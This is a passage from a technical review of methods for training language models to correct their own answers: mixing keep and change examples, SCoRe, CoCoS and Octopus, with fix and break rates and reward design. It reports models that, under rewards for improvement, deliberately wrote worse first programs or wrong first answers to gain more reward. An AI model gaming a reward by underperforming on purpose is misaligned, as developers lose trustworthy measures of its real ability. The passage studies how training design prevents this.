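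| Dataset | Training | First → second accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Plain | 39.3 → 40.3 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| | Keep only | 30.3 → 34.2 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| | Change only | 33.1 → 42.2 | 23.2 | 19.5 |
| | Mixture | 36.0 → 44.2 | 18.4 | 10.1 |
| MMLU | Plain | 48.6 → 48.9 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| | Keep only | 26.4 → 26.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | Change only | 47.6 → 27.4 | 47.6 | 94.9 |
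| | Mixture | 51.2 → 55.5 | 24.0 | 14.5 |
| BoolQ | Plain | 63.6 → 63.8 | 42.8 | 24.2 |
| | Keep only | 53.8 → 53.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| | Change only | 58.8 → 41.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| | Mixture | 62.4 → 74.0 | 57.8 | 16.3 |

Models trained on only one kind of example learned shortcuts. On MMLU and BoolQ, a model can get every keep example right by copying the answer it is shown, so it learns almost nothing about the questions and its first answers are less accurate. The keep-only model scored 26.4% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. The change-only models learned to reject whatever answer they were shown.

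A high fix rate on yes-or-no questions doesn't show that a model can find its mistakes, because a model that always switches its answer fixes every error. The change-only BoolQ model came very close to doing that. If a model switches a random 40% of its answers, it will switch about 40% of its wrong answers and about 40% of its right ones. Only a gap between these two rates shows that the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

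Yang and colleagues say the mixture avoids the trade-off between fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones. The results on BoolQ support this claim. The gap between the two rates was 41.5 points for the mixture and 18.6 for plain fine-tuning, and the mixture did better on both rates.

On the other two datasets, the gain came almost entirely from fewer breaks. The mixture's fix rate on MMLU was 24.0%, compared with 28.6% for plain fine-tuning, and on GSM8K it was only 0.7 percentage points higher. Plain fine-tuning is also a weak baseline, because it gives the model no practice at reviewing.

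On GSM8K, the change-only model fixed a larger share of its wrong answers than the mixture model did, but it also broke nearly twice as large a share of its right answers. If both models had started from the mixture model's first-answer accuracy of 36.0%, these rates would have given almost the same second-answer accuracy, 43.8% for the change-only model and 44.2% for the mixture model. So most of the mixture model's lead in final accuracy came from its better first answers.

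Those first answers were still worse than the plain model's on GSM8K and BoolQ. Yang and colleagues therefore added the mixture to the plain training data, and the resulting model did well on both first and second answers. A developer who already has a fine-tuning set can do this with little extra work, since an ordinary question with a known answer is easy to turn into either kind of example.

### Choosing the share of keep examples

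To find the best proportion, Yang and colleagues held the size of the BoolQ training set constant and varied the share of keep examples, training three models with different random seeds at each setting. Both rates fell steadily as the share rose. Second accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at about 40% keep examples.

That figure probably won't carry over to other models and tasks. The model got about 62% of first answers right, and the questions had only two possible answers. By the break-even rule, a model with more accurate first answers needs a lower break rate for reviewing to improve its accuracy, so it probably also needs more keep examples.

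Results from a much weaker starting point fit this reasoning. Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina (2025), in *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models*, trained two small open models on 500 factual questions and tested them on 500 others. In each round, a model wrote first answers and corrections, and the researchers trained it on those that passed a filter. One filter accepted only wrong answers that had become right. The other also accepted right answers that stayed right.

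They also varied whether the first answers came from the original model or the latest one, and whether each round of training started from the original or the latest weights. For Phi3-mini, which answered 29.4% of questions correctly before training, the best second accuracy in any round was as follows:

| First answers from | Training starts from | Improvements only (%) | With keep examples (%) |
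|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Original model | Latest model | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| Latest model | Original model | 38.4 | 35.6 |
| Latest model | Latest model | 39.4 | 35.6 |

Examples that keep a correct first answer never helped Phi3-mini. They didn't help Qwen-2.5-1.5B either, though the differences there were at most one point. On MATH, however, they raised the second-attempt accuracy of Gemini trained with STaR from 41.2% to 54.0%. Gemini got many first answers right but, without these examples, changed about a third of them to wrong ones. About 70% of Phi3-mini's first answers were wrong, so it had more to gain from changing its answers.

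The evidence is fairly thin, however. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran each setting once, and one percentage point of accuracy is only five questions. They also picked the best round by its score on the test questions, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

*DICE* (2025) describes a small model that revises a larger model's answers, which isn't self-correction but involves the same choice of training examples. The researchers built four sets of 5,000 MATH examples in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the first answers were right. The more right answers the small model saw in training, the more often it kept the larger model's answer and the less damage it did. Training with only 25% right answers gave poor results with every large model they tried, so caution helps when the first answers come from a stronger model.

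*MedReflect* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In a set of 2,000 medical training examples, the researchers replaced ordinary right answers with examples of a mistake and its correction. Accuracy rose on most tests as the share of corrections grew, and was generally highest when every example was a correction. But they measured overall accuracy, which can rise because the model gives better first answers, so the result doesn't show whether such a model would keep its right answers when reviewing them.

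*First Try Matters* (2025) separates the two effects, using reasoning models that check and revise their answers within a single response. The researchers collected two responses from Qwen3-8B to each of a set of maths problems. In one, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in the other, it only confirmed answers that were already right. They then built five training sets, varying the share of problems that used the correcting response from 0% to 100%.

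Training on more corrections did not make the models more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Any improvement came mainly from better first answers. The proportion of examples in which the answer changes may therefore affect how readily a model revises its answers much more than how well it revises them.

An experiment in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) supports that reading. Activation steering means altering a model's internal signals as it writes, which can push the response off topic. To teach Llama-3.1-8B to notice and recover, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write responses that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They mixed these with normal responses in proportions from 10% to 90%.

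When trained on more correction examples, Llama started over more often, but the share of new attempts that improved on the old one stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to sound as if it was correcting itself without learning how to do so, or that its success rate had a limit this training could not raise. In either case, adding more correction examples would be unlikely to help.

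### Choosing whose mistakes to use

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest generating the first answers with the model being trained and regenerating them as it changes. Experiments by Moskvoretskii and colleagues mostly support this. In seven of the eight settings they tried across the two models, using first answers from the latest model raised the peak accuracy of second answers. The exception was Phi3-mini with keep examples and training from the latest weights, where it lowered the peak from 37.4% to 35.6%.

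A weak model may not produce enough successful corrections to train on. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled one first answer and one correction per question, Qwen-2.5-1.5B produced none in the first round. It could learn from larger samples, and the researchers settled on five first answers per question and five corrections per answer, which worked best. Phi3-mini could learn from just one of each, though it did slightly better with more corrections.

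Taking examples from a stronger source avoids this problem but has a drawback. Yang and colleagues used Llama3-8B to write the GSM8K examples for Llama2-7B, and for MMLU and BoolQ they picked a wrong option at random. Random mistakes are easy to produce, but a model seldom errs at random, and its real errors are likely to be harder for it to recognise.

The correct answers also need to be chosen carefully. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 92.5% on GSM8K before training. Its score fell to 83.09% after fine-tuning on the dataset's own worked solutions, which are written in a different style of reasoning, but rose to 94.62% when it was fine-tuned instead on solutions it had written itself. A developer who used the dataset's solutions as second answers could make the model's reasoning worse in the same way and mistake this for a failure of self-correction.

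Another choice is how much of a mistaken attempt to include. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes training models to recover from truncated failed attempts. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, cutting the reasoning at half its length generally worked better than cutting it at three quarters. The researchers suggest that by three quarters the model is often too far into a flawed line of reasoning to recover easily, which makes the training signal noisy.

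The topic of the mistakes seems to matter less. Models often correct an error in a user's text but leave the same error alone in their own, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls a blind spot. Fine-tuning on examples of errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76.0%, and examples from outside mathematics improved correction in mathematics too. The researchers conclude that such data mainly activate a general habit of correcting, so the improvement again comes more from willingness to revise than from skill.

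### Filtering the corrections

The simplest filter keeps every example whose second answer is right. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) used this rule to train Llama-3.1-8B on its own reviews, and also removed reviews that got stuck in repetitive loops. The researchers combined these examples with the rest of their training data because they had found that training on one set after the other could make the model forget what it learned from the first.

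A filter like this determines the share of keep examples, so the developer doesn't choose it. On MATH, Gemini before self-correction training kept a right answer on 36.8% of problems and fixed a wrong one on 4.6%, so 89% of the examples that passed the filter would be keep examples. The imbalance grows as models get better. Developers should count the keep and change examples after filtering, then sample from each group to get the mix they want.

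In the Phi3-mini runs where each round started from the latest weights, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that improvement tended to be smaller when a filter let more corrections into the training data (a correlation of −0.51). They attribute this to noise from loose filtering. A correct final answer can come from unsound reasoning, and their scoring rule counted an answer as correct if it merely contained the expected words.

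Developers also choose which parts of each example the model should imitate. Examples in which the answer changes contain a wrong first answer, and ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to write that too. In *Small Language Model Can Self-Correct*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2024) left the wrong answers out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The wrong answer stayed in the model's input, but the model learned to produce only the verdict on it and the correction that followed.

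Six models of 6 to 13 billion parameters were trained on about 15,000 examples, more of them with wrong first answers than with right ones. When the training loss included the wrong answers, CuteGPT-13B judged only 1.6% of its answers on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, to be right. When the loss excluded them, it judged 40.8% to be right, close to its actual first-answer accuracy of 37.2%. That accuracy was also higher than the 28.6% it reached when the loss included the wrong answers.

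Even so, the same examples affected models very differently. With the mistakes left out, CuteGPT-13B corrected 78 of its 314 wrong answers and changed 54 of its 186 right answers to wrong ones. Llama2-7B accepted 99.6% of its answers, though nearly half were wrong, and it corrected no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones. A proportion that leads one model to change too many answers can lead another to change too few, so a developer has to measure the result for each model.

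### What to watch during training

A model's loss on held-out correction examples can improve without the model getting better at correcting. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) describes a pilot that replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of the usual training steps for two Qwen3 models with training on verified corrections. The more correction training the models had, the better they predicted held-out corrections. But when they had to continue from a mistake themselves, all three versions were less accurate than models with the usual training. The pilot had only 25 test questions for one model and 20 for the other, and both models already got 86–92% right, so there was little room to improve.

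A better check is to have the model answer and review a held-out set of questions at regular intervals, recording its first-answer accuracy, fix rate, break rate and change rate. If the fix, break and change rates all fall towards zero, the model is collapsing to no change. Also testing the model on a stored set of old first answers can reveal distribution shift. In the Gemini experiments, corrections of stored answers improved while corrections of fresh ones got worse, so testing only on the stored set would have hidden the decline.

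The accuracy of a model's first answers matters because net gain is easier to achieve when those answers are poor. As *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) points out, a developer who picks the version of a model with the largest net gain will tend to pick one with worse first answers. Han and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA are a clear example. When CuteGPT-13B's training had included the wrong answers in the loss, review raised its accuracy by 13.7 points, from 20.5% to 34.2%. When it had not, review added only 2.3 points, from 35.6% to 37.9%, but accuracy was higher both before and after review.

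A shrinking net gain can also be a good sign. As Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained Phi3-mini from its latest weights, its first answers improved until they were about as accurate as its second ones, with peaks of 39.2% and 39.4%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to make the corrections in its first answers, but it might equally have stopped revising. They did not report fix and break rates, which would help distinguish these explanations.

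Some apparent fixes and breaks are only formatting failures. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that the same models seemed to lose accuracy through revision under one set of prompts and gain it under another. With the first set, revisions were often cut off before the final answer, so the scoring program marked them wrong. With the better prompts, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first answers, so a revision could count as a correction when the model had only stated its answer more clearly. Fine-tuning often changes how a model formats its answers, so an evaluator should count unreadable answers separately, before and after training.

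## Keeping reinforcement learning from ending all answer changes

Reinforcement learning avoids the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found with fine-tuning, because the model always trains on its current mistakes. But the model can still learn to leave its answers unchanged. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* begins with the simplest two-turn training, in which Gemini 1.5 Flash solved a MATH problem, reviewed its solution, and received a reward if the second answer was right.

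Since only the second answer earned a reward, the researchers expected it to become more accurate than the first. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the rate at which the model changed its answers fell quickly. The first answers improved without any reward because the same weights produce both answers, so training that helps a model solve a problem on its second attempt usually helps on its first attempt too.

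### Why repeating is easier to learn than correcting

Suppose one model gets 60% of its first answers right and 70% right after reviewing them, while another gets 70% right the first time and never changes an answer. If each right answer earns a reward of 1 and only the second answer counts, both models average 0.70 per problem. If both answers count, the first model averages 1.30 and the second averages 1.40, so the model that never revises gets the higher reward.

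Kumar and colleagues argue that both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, because a large model can learn to get those right on the first attempt. It will still make mistakes on new problems, and a model that has only learned to repeat its first answer can't fix them. They compare this to a known problem in meta-learning, where a model trained to learn new tasks from a few examples may memorise the training tasks and ignore the examples.

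Gemini's behaviour before training probably also pushed it toward changing fewer answers, since doing so could raise its reward quickly. If the training problems were like the MATH test problems, the model would have earned eight times as many rewards for keeping right answers as for fixing wrong ones. And when a review changed whether an answer was right, it turned a right answer into a wrong one more than three times out of four.

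The habit of keeping the first answer then sustains itself, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's own samples, and a model that rarely changes its answers will rarely produce a successful correction.

### SCoRe's two stages

In response, Kumar and colleagues developed SCoRe, which trains the model in two stages. In Stage I, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. Since its first answers can't change much, the model has to raise its reward by giving better second answers.

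The penalty on the first answer has a weight of 0.1 in mathematics and 0.25 in programming, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty that covers both answers. In mathematics, a first answer with a divergence of 5 would reduce the reward by 0.5, half the reward for a right second answer. The researchers temporarily hold back improvement in the first answer to break the link between the two answers, even though a better first answer should lead to a better second one.

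Stage II starts from the resulting model, removes the extra penalty and rewards both answers. A bonus for correcting wrong answers and a penalty for changing correct answers to wrong ones, which the next section covers, discourage the model from going back to repeating its first answer. In some experiments, the researchers also had the model review stored first answers from the original Gemini. They found this especially useful when training data was limited.

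*MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies a similar plan to a model that writes code to reproduce a given chart. In the first stage, the model writes one program and several revisions of it, and is trained only on the revisions. All the revisions start from the same program, so one can outscore another only by being a better revision. The current model writes the starting programs, so they get better as it does and become harder to improve on. The second stage trains the model on the first program and its revision together.

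### SCoRe's results

The fix and break rates in this table are calculated from the published shares of all problems.

| Test and training | First → second accuracy (%) | Fixed / broken (% of all problems) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6 → 41.4 | 4.6 / 15.8 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | 5.8 / 1.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval, untrained | 53.7 → 56.7 | 7.9 / 4.9 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
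| HumanEval, Pair-SFT | 56.1 → 54.3 | 4.3 / 6.1 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 → 64.6 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 31.9 | 5.7 |

The paper's summary of the MATH result uses two different denominators. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. The share of all problems on which it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. As a share of right first answers, these changes fell from 30.0% to 2.3%.

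Most of the improvement on MATH came from breaking fewer answers. On 500 test problems, the model fixed 29 wrong answers after SCoRe training, up from 23 before, and broke 7 correct ones, down from 79. Its fix rate also improved, because it had fewer wrong answers to fix. At the old rate, it would have fixed only about 19 of the 200 that remained. Its break-even accuracy rose from about 24% to 86%, well above its first-attempt accuracy of 60%.

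The programming result is better evidence that a model can learn to correct itself. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. After training, the model's review fixed 25 of the 164 programs, up from 13, and broke 5, down from 8. First answers were slightly less accurate than before training, so the gain in final accuracy came entirely from the review.

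Models trained with SCoRe and with Pair-SFT, the fine-tuning method from the previous section, were about equally good at repairing PaLM 2's faulty programs, with success rates of 60.6% and 59.8% respectively. But when they reviewed their own programs, the SCoRe model fixed 31.9% of the wrong ones and the Pair-SFT model fixed only 9.8%.

Some of SCoRe's corrections are simple. In one problem, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product as 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On review, it replaced the 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 24 and then the right answer, 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the trained model tended to write out more steps in calculations like this one, which made a right answer more likely.

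To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed or replaced them one at a time:

| Training on MATH | First → second accuracy (%) | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 → 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Reward for a single answer only | 61.8 → 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 → 61.4 | +2.2 |
| STaR instead of reinforcement learning in Stage II | 56.2 → 58.4 | +2.2 |

Training the model to give a single answer produced the best first answers, but accuracy fell when the model reviewed them. Without Stage I, the net gain was 2.2 points instead of 4.4, and second accuracy was 3 points lower. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR, which imitates the model's successful attempts, lowered both accuracies by several points, even though it started from the same Stage I model. The differences in net gain are fairly small, however. On 500 problems, a gain of 4.4 points is 22 answers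 and a gain of 2.2 points is 11. The paper also gives no separate figures for fixes and breaks in these versions.

SCoRe also gained less from repeated reviews than its first review would suggest. If the model kept fixing 14.5% of its wrong answers and breaking 2.3% of its right ones, accuracy would rise from 64.4% to about 68% after a second review and 71% after a third. In tests of up to ten attempts, accuracy rose only slightly after the second answer and then levelled off. Kumar and colleagues suggest the later answers differ too much from those the model reviewed in training, which covered only one review.

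A model that gets a second attempt should do better than one that doesn't, so the researchers also compared reviewing answers with sampling more of them. Taking a majority vote over 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions and reviewing each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

### A comparison with plain two-turn training

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a method, covered in a later section, in which a model revises its answer only when its own check finds an error. For comparison, they re-implemented SCoRe and ran plain two-turn training without SCoRe's separate first stage. The table shows the accuracy of first and second answers on the 500 MATH test problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama3-8B, and the average accuracy over four mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B.

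| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single answer only | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain two-turn | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the change rate fell sharply during plain two-turn training, as it had for Gemini, and SCoRe only partly prevented this. Yet the two methods ended within 0.1 points of each other. Although the model trained with the plain method had largely stopped changing its answers, reviewing them still produced a net gain of 1.9 points. It must therefore have fixed at least 5% of its wrong answers, since breaking right answers can only reduce the gain.

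The additional answer changes under SCoRe did not increase accuracy. They must have replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers, or corrected some answers while making an equal number of correct ones wrong. Jiang and colleagues report accuracies and change rates, which aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

Suppose a model gets 620 of 1,000 answers right before review. After one kind of training, it changes 25 answers, fixing 22 and breaking 3. After another, it changes 150, fixing 50, breaking 31 and replacing 69 wrong answers with different wrong ones. Both versions gain 19 right answers, so the lower change rate has not hurt final accuracy. But the second version fixes 13% of its wrong answers and the first only 6%, so the second would gain more if training could stop it breaking right answers. A developer who sees the change rate fall should therefore check what share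 of wrong answers the model fixes before concluding that training has made it too conservative.

SCoRe did somewhat better with Qwen2.5-7B. The average accuracy of its second answers was 0.5 points higher than with plain two-turn training, and its net gain was 2.6 points instead of 1.1. About two thirds of the difference in net gain came from SCoRe's less accurate first answers.

The re-implementation also differs from the original method in ways that could have weakened it. Jiang and colleagues found REINFORCE unstable, so they used PPO, a more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithm. They weighted the improvement bonus at 1 instead of 10, though they report that higher weights did not help. They also used no KL regularisation. If that applied to Stage I as well, their version lacked the penalty meant to hold the first answers in place.

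The models also differed before training. A review lowered Gemini's accuracy by 11.2 points but Qwen2.5-1.5B's by only 0.8, so training had a much smaller loss to reverse in Qwen. The comparison shows that a developer should try plain two-turn training first and that a sharp fall in the change rate isn't enough reason to reject it, though it doesn't show that SCoRe failed on Gemini.

### Small models that hardly edit

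Gemini changed many answers before training, but some small models change very few. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP. Before training, the model fixed 1.4% of all programs when reviewing them and broke 0.6%. When the second program was wrong, it was almost identical to the first 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

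When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's Stage I on this model, training broke down. The KL penalty on the first program grew out of control, and the reward fell to zero. They suggest that the model's two programs were nearly the same, so any training that changed the second would also change the first and trigger the penalty.

Two tests support their explanation. Training was stable when they removed the penalty on the first program. It was also stable with the full penalty when they fine-tuned the model beforehand on examples that paired its own first programs with second programs written by Gemini. This fine-tuning taught the model to write a second program that differed from the first. Stage I therefore seems to need a model that already makes substantial revisions at least some of the time.

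Their own method, CoCoS, has no special penalty on the first program and uses a different reward. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two programs, the total reward is

(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁

where γ sets how much the first program's score counts. Each score is the share of tests that the program passes, so a revision can earn something for partial progress. With γ = 0, only the improvement counted, and the model learned to make its first program worse on purpose. With γ = 1, the formula reduces to *r*₂, the same reward as in plain two-turn training, and the model failed to learn self-correction. Cho and colleagues settled on 0.5.

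At that setting, fixing a completely wrong program earns 1 and keeping a fully right one earns 0.5, so a model could in principle still gain by writing a wrong program first and then fixing it. But first programs scored 45.0% after training, slightly above the original model's 43.8% with examples in the prompt.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B on MBPP | First → second accuracy (%) | Fix rate (%) | Break rate (%) |
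|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with examples in the prompt | 43.8 → 44.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the second program only | 46.4 → 48.6 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| CoCoS | 45.0 → 54.2 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

The two trained models have almost the same break rates, so CoCoS did better because it fixed more wrong programs. Giving credit for partial progress raised second-attempt accuracy to 54.2%, compared with 51.2% when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

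Results for other small models varied. With CoCoS, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B improved from 48.2% on its first programs to 60.4% after review, but Llama-3.2-1B improved only from 57.2% to 59.4%, because most of its improvement from training was already in its first programs. Training DeepSeek-Coder only on its second program gave a larger net gain on review than CoCoS, 19.0 points instead of 12.2, but only from 36.4% to 55.4%, so CoCoS produced better final programs.

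### Reflections that only confirm the first answer

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The models' responses contain many passages that appear to reconsider an answer, but few of these reflections change it. *First Try Matters* compares the first answer in a response with the final one, across eight reasoning models and several mathematics tests. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the response's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

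The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. They gave a first answer much earlier on problems from MATH than on the harder AIME competition problems, and checked it more afterwards. A low share of corrections is to be expected where first answers are nearly always right, and confirming a right answer does no harm beyond the extra computation. It is more worrying that the models spend the fewest checks on the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

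Revising more does not help if the new answer has the same flaw. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task in which they had to generate or search for items and then reflect on their failures. In 85.36% of attempts, reflection led to the same type of failure as before. Some of this repetition could be due to chance if most failures fall into a few types. Models marketed as reasoning models gained no more from reflection than the others.

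Ordinary reinforcement learning can also leave a model with little ability to revise answers in a language it handles poorly. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models on Korean problems, rewarding them for correct final answers and for following a set format. They then showed each model 100 wrong solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MATH. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 4% to 10% of them. Qwen3-8B corrected 29% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K.

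These figures show that rewarding right answers was not enough to make the models good at revising. Kim and colleagues give no correction rates from before the training, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning made the models more reluctant to change their answers. Reinforcement learning worked better after fine-tuning had taught the models to reason from Korean questions, which again suggests that it builds on abilities the model already has.

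### Octopus: building corrections from separate attempts

If useful revisions are too rare to learn from, a developer can try to construct them. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, ICML, 2026) presents Octopus, a method that does this for models that answer questions about images.

They first measured how often revisions helped. Adding the word "Wait" to the end of responses from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to make it think again, fixed a wrong answer on 0.3% of questions and broke a right one on 0.2%. Adding "Alternatively" fixed none and broke 0.3%. They also tried reinforcement learning with a prompt that encouraged the model to correct itself, but still less than 1% of responses contained a useful correction. The model rarely changed right answers to wrong ones either, so it mostly kept its first answer.

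In Octopus, each response contains a complete attempt, a marker that starts the correction, and another complete attempt. The model answers each question eight times. Octopus then combines first attempts with second attempts from any of the eight responses, which makes 64 possible pairs.

Suppose that in five of the eight responses both attempts are right, and in the other three both are wrong. The model hasn't corrected anything, but the three wrong first attempts and five right second attempts can be combined into 15 examples of a successful correction. Octopus keeps the eight original responses and adds eight combined ones, in this case three successful corrections and five examples that end in a wrong answer. The full set then has eight right and eight wrong final answers. This balance matters because the training algorithm compares the responses to a question with one another and learns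 little when nearly all of them earn the same reward.

A second attempt might not make sense when paired with a different first attempt if it refers to details that the new one lacks. Ding and colleagues therefore began by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related model, on about 10,000 examples in which each attempt was self-contained. The model wrote the first attempts, and a larger model that was shown the right answer wrote the second ones.

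The second attempt in a combined example was not a response to the first, so it may succeed without identifying what went wrong. The model may then learn to solve the question again from scratch more than to look for a mistake. Pair-SFT has the same weakness, but Octopus also trains on failed attempts and builds new examples as the model changes.

Reinforcement learning normally makes a whole response more likely when it ends in a right answer. If the first attempt in that response was wrong, this would also teach the model to repeat the mistake. Octopus prevents this by masking, or leaving some of the text out of the training update.

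In the first stage, Octopus masks every first attempt, so only the second attempts affect the update. As in SCoRe, a KL penalty holds the first attempts close to those of a reference model. In the second stage, Octopus removes the KL penalty and also trains on the first attempts, but only if both attempts were right or both were wrong. When a right attempt follows a wrong one, it rewards only the right one.

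Masking seems necessary because simpler rewards did not work. With an ordinary reward for the final answer, accuracy before and after the correction marker stayed nearly the same throughout training, so the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw over two turns also happens within one response. Adding a reward for improvement led the model to give wrong first answers on purpose, which the next section discusses.

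Ding and colleagues tested versions of the method on seven benchmarks for questions about images:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 63.4 |
| Octopus without combined examples | 67.4 |
| Octopus with randomly combined examples | 68.6 |
| Octopus without the first stage | 69.8 |
| Full Octopus | 71.7 |

Pairing attempts at random helped much less than choosing the pairs, so the gain did not come only from having more examples. Training collapsed in another variant that also swapped first and second attempts, because the two kinds of attempt had become too different.

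Octopus had only a small advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning. The best standard method, GSPO, reached 70.7% with 16 newly written responses per question, 1.0 point below Octopus. But Octopus needed only eight, and each training step took 72% as long. A developer might therefore choose Octopus to save compute, even if the correction itself added little.

These averages cover only final answers, so better first attempts can raise them. Ding and colleagues also plotted accuracy on one of the benchmarks, MMStar, before and after the correction marker, and the second attempts were more accurate. This is evidence of a net gain, but the plot doesn't show separate fix and break rates.

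One of their examples shows the difference between a brief check and a full second attempt. The model had to count the years in which a line on a chart was above 4%. It read the 2010 value as 4.1% but wrote that this was not over 4, and counted five years. Still within its first attempt, it wrote "Wait, let me recount", listed the same five years and kept its answer. After the correction marker, it went through every year from the beginning, included 2010 and gave the right answer, six.

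## Setting rewards for fixing and penalties for breaking

In SCoRe's second stage, the model earns a reward for each right answer and a bonus that depends on whether the review helped. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* defines the bonus as

α(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is positive for a fix, negative for a break, and zero if the second answer is right or wrong just as the first was. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and used 10 for both mathematics and programming.

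Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward for the two answers is:

| Outcome | Total reward | No bonus | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right kept | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right broken | 1 − α | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong fixed | 1 + α | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Wrong kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows follow from one formula:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

By the time the model reviews its answer, r₁ can no longer change, so a right second answer earns 1 + α more than a wrong one whatever the first answer was. With α = 10, keeping a right answer instead of breaking it raises the total from −9 to 2, and fixing a wrong answer instead of leaving it raises the total from 0 to 11, a difference of 11 in both cases. The bonus therefore widens the reward gap between right and wrong second answers without favouring either keeping or changing the first answer.

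### What the bonus adds to training

Kumar and colleagues credit each answer only with its own reward and add the bonus to the second answer's, which makes the second answer's total (1 + α)r₂ − αr₁. The −αr₁ term is the same whatever the model writes in its review, so on average it doesn't push the model towards any particular second answer. A bonus with α = 10 should therefore have the same average effect as counting the second answer's reward eleven times. This calculation is not in the paper, which describes the bonus as a way to emphasise changes between right and wrong.

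Counting the second answer eleven times gives it more weight relative to the first answer and the KL penalty. The bonus probably also makes training less noisy. A plain elevenfold reward would give 11 for every right answer the model kept, even though the review didn't improve it. With the bonus, the second answer earns 1 if it keeps a right answer, 11 if it fixes a wrong one and −10 if it breaks a right one, so the largest updates come from reviews that changed whether the answer was right.

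When Kumar and colleagues removed the bonus, first-answer accuracy on MATH stayed at 60.0%, but second-answer accuracy fell from 64.4% to 62.6%, so the net gain fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. The model trained with the bonus got nine more second answers right, which could have come from more fixes, fewer breaks or both.

Jiang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they added the same bonus to PAG with α = 1. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 64.7% on MATH without the bonus and 64.4% with it. The bonus helped only when they also rescaled the training signal separately for the model's answers and for its checks of those answers, and then accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 65.2%. The smaller effect may be partly because they trained without a KL penalty, so there was no such restraint on the second answer for the bonus to loosen.

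### When a wrong first answer earns more

If α is above 1, a wrong answer that the model fixes earns more than a right answer that it keeps. With α = 10, the totals are 11 and 2. If training credits the total to both answers, the model can earn more by getting the first one wrong and then fixing it.

Whether this pays off depends on the fix rate c and the break rate k. From the table, a wrong first answer earns c(1 + α) on average and a right one earns 2 − k(1 + α). The wrong answer therefore earns more when

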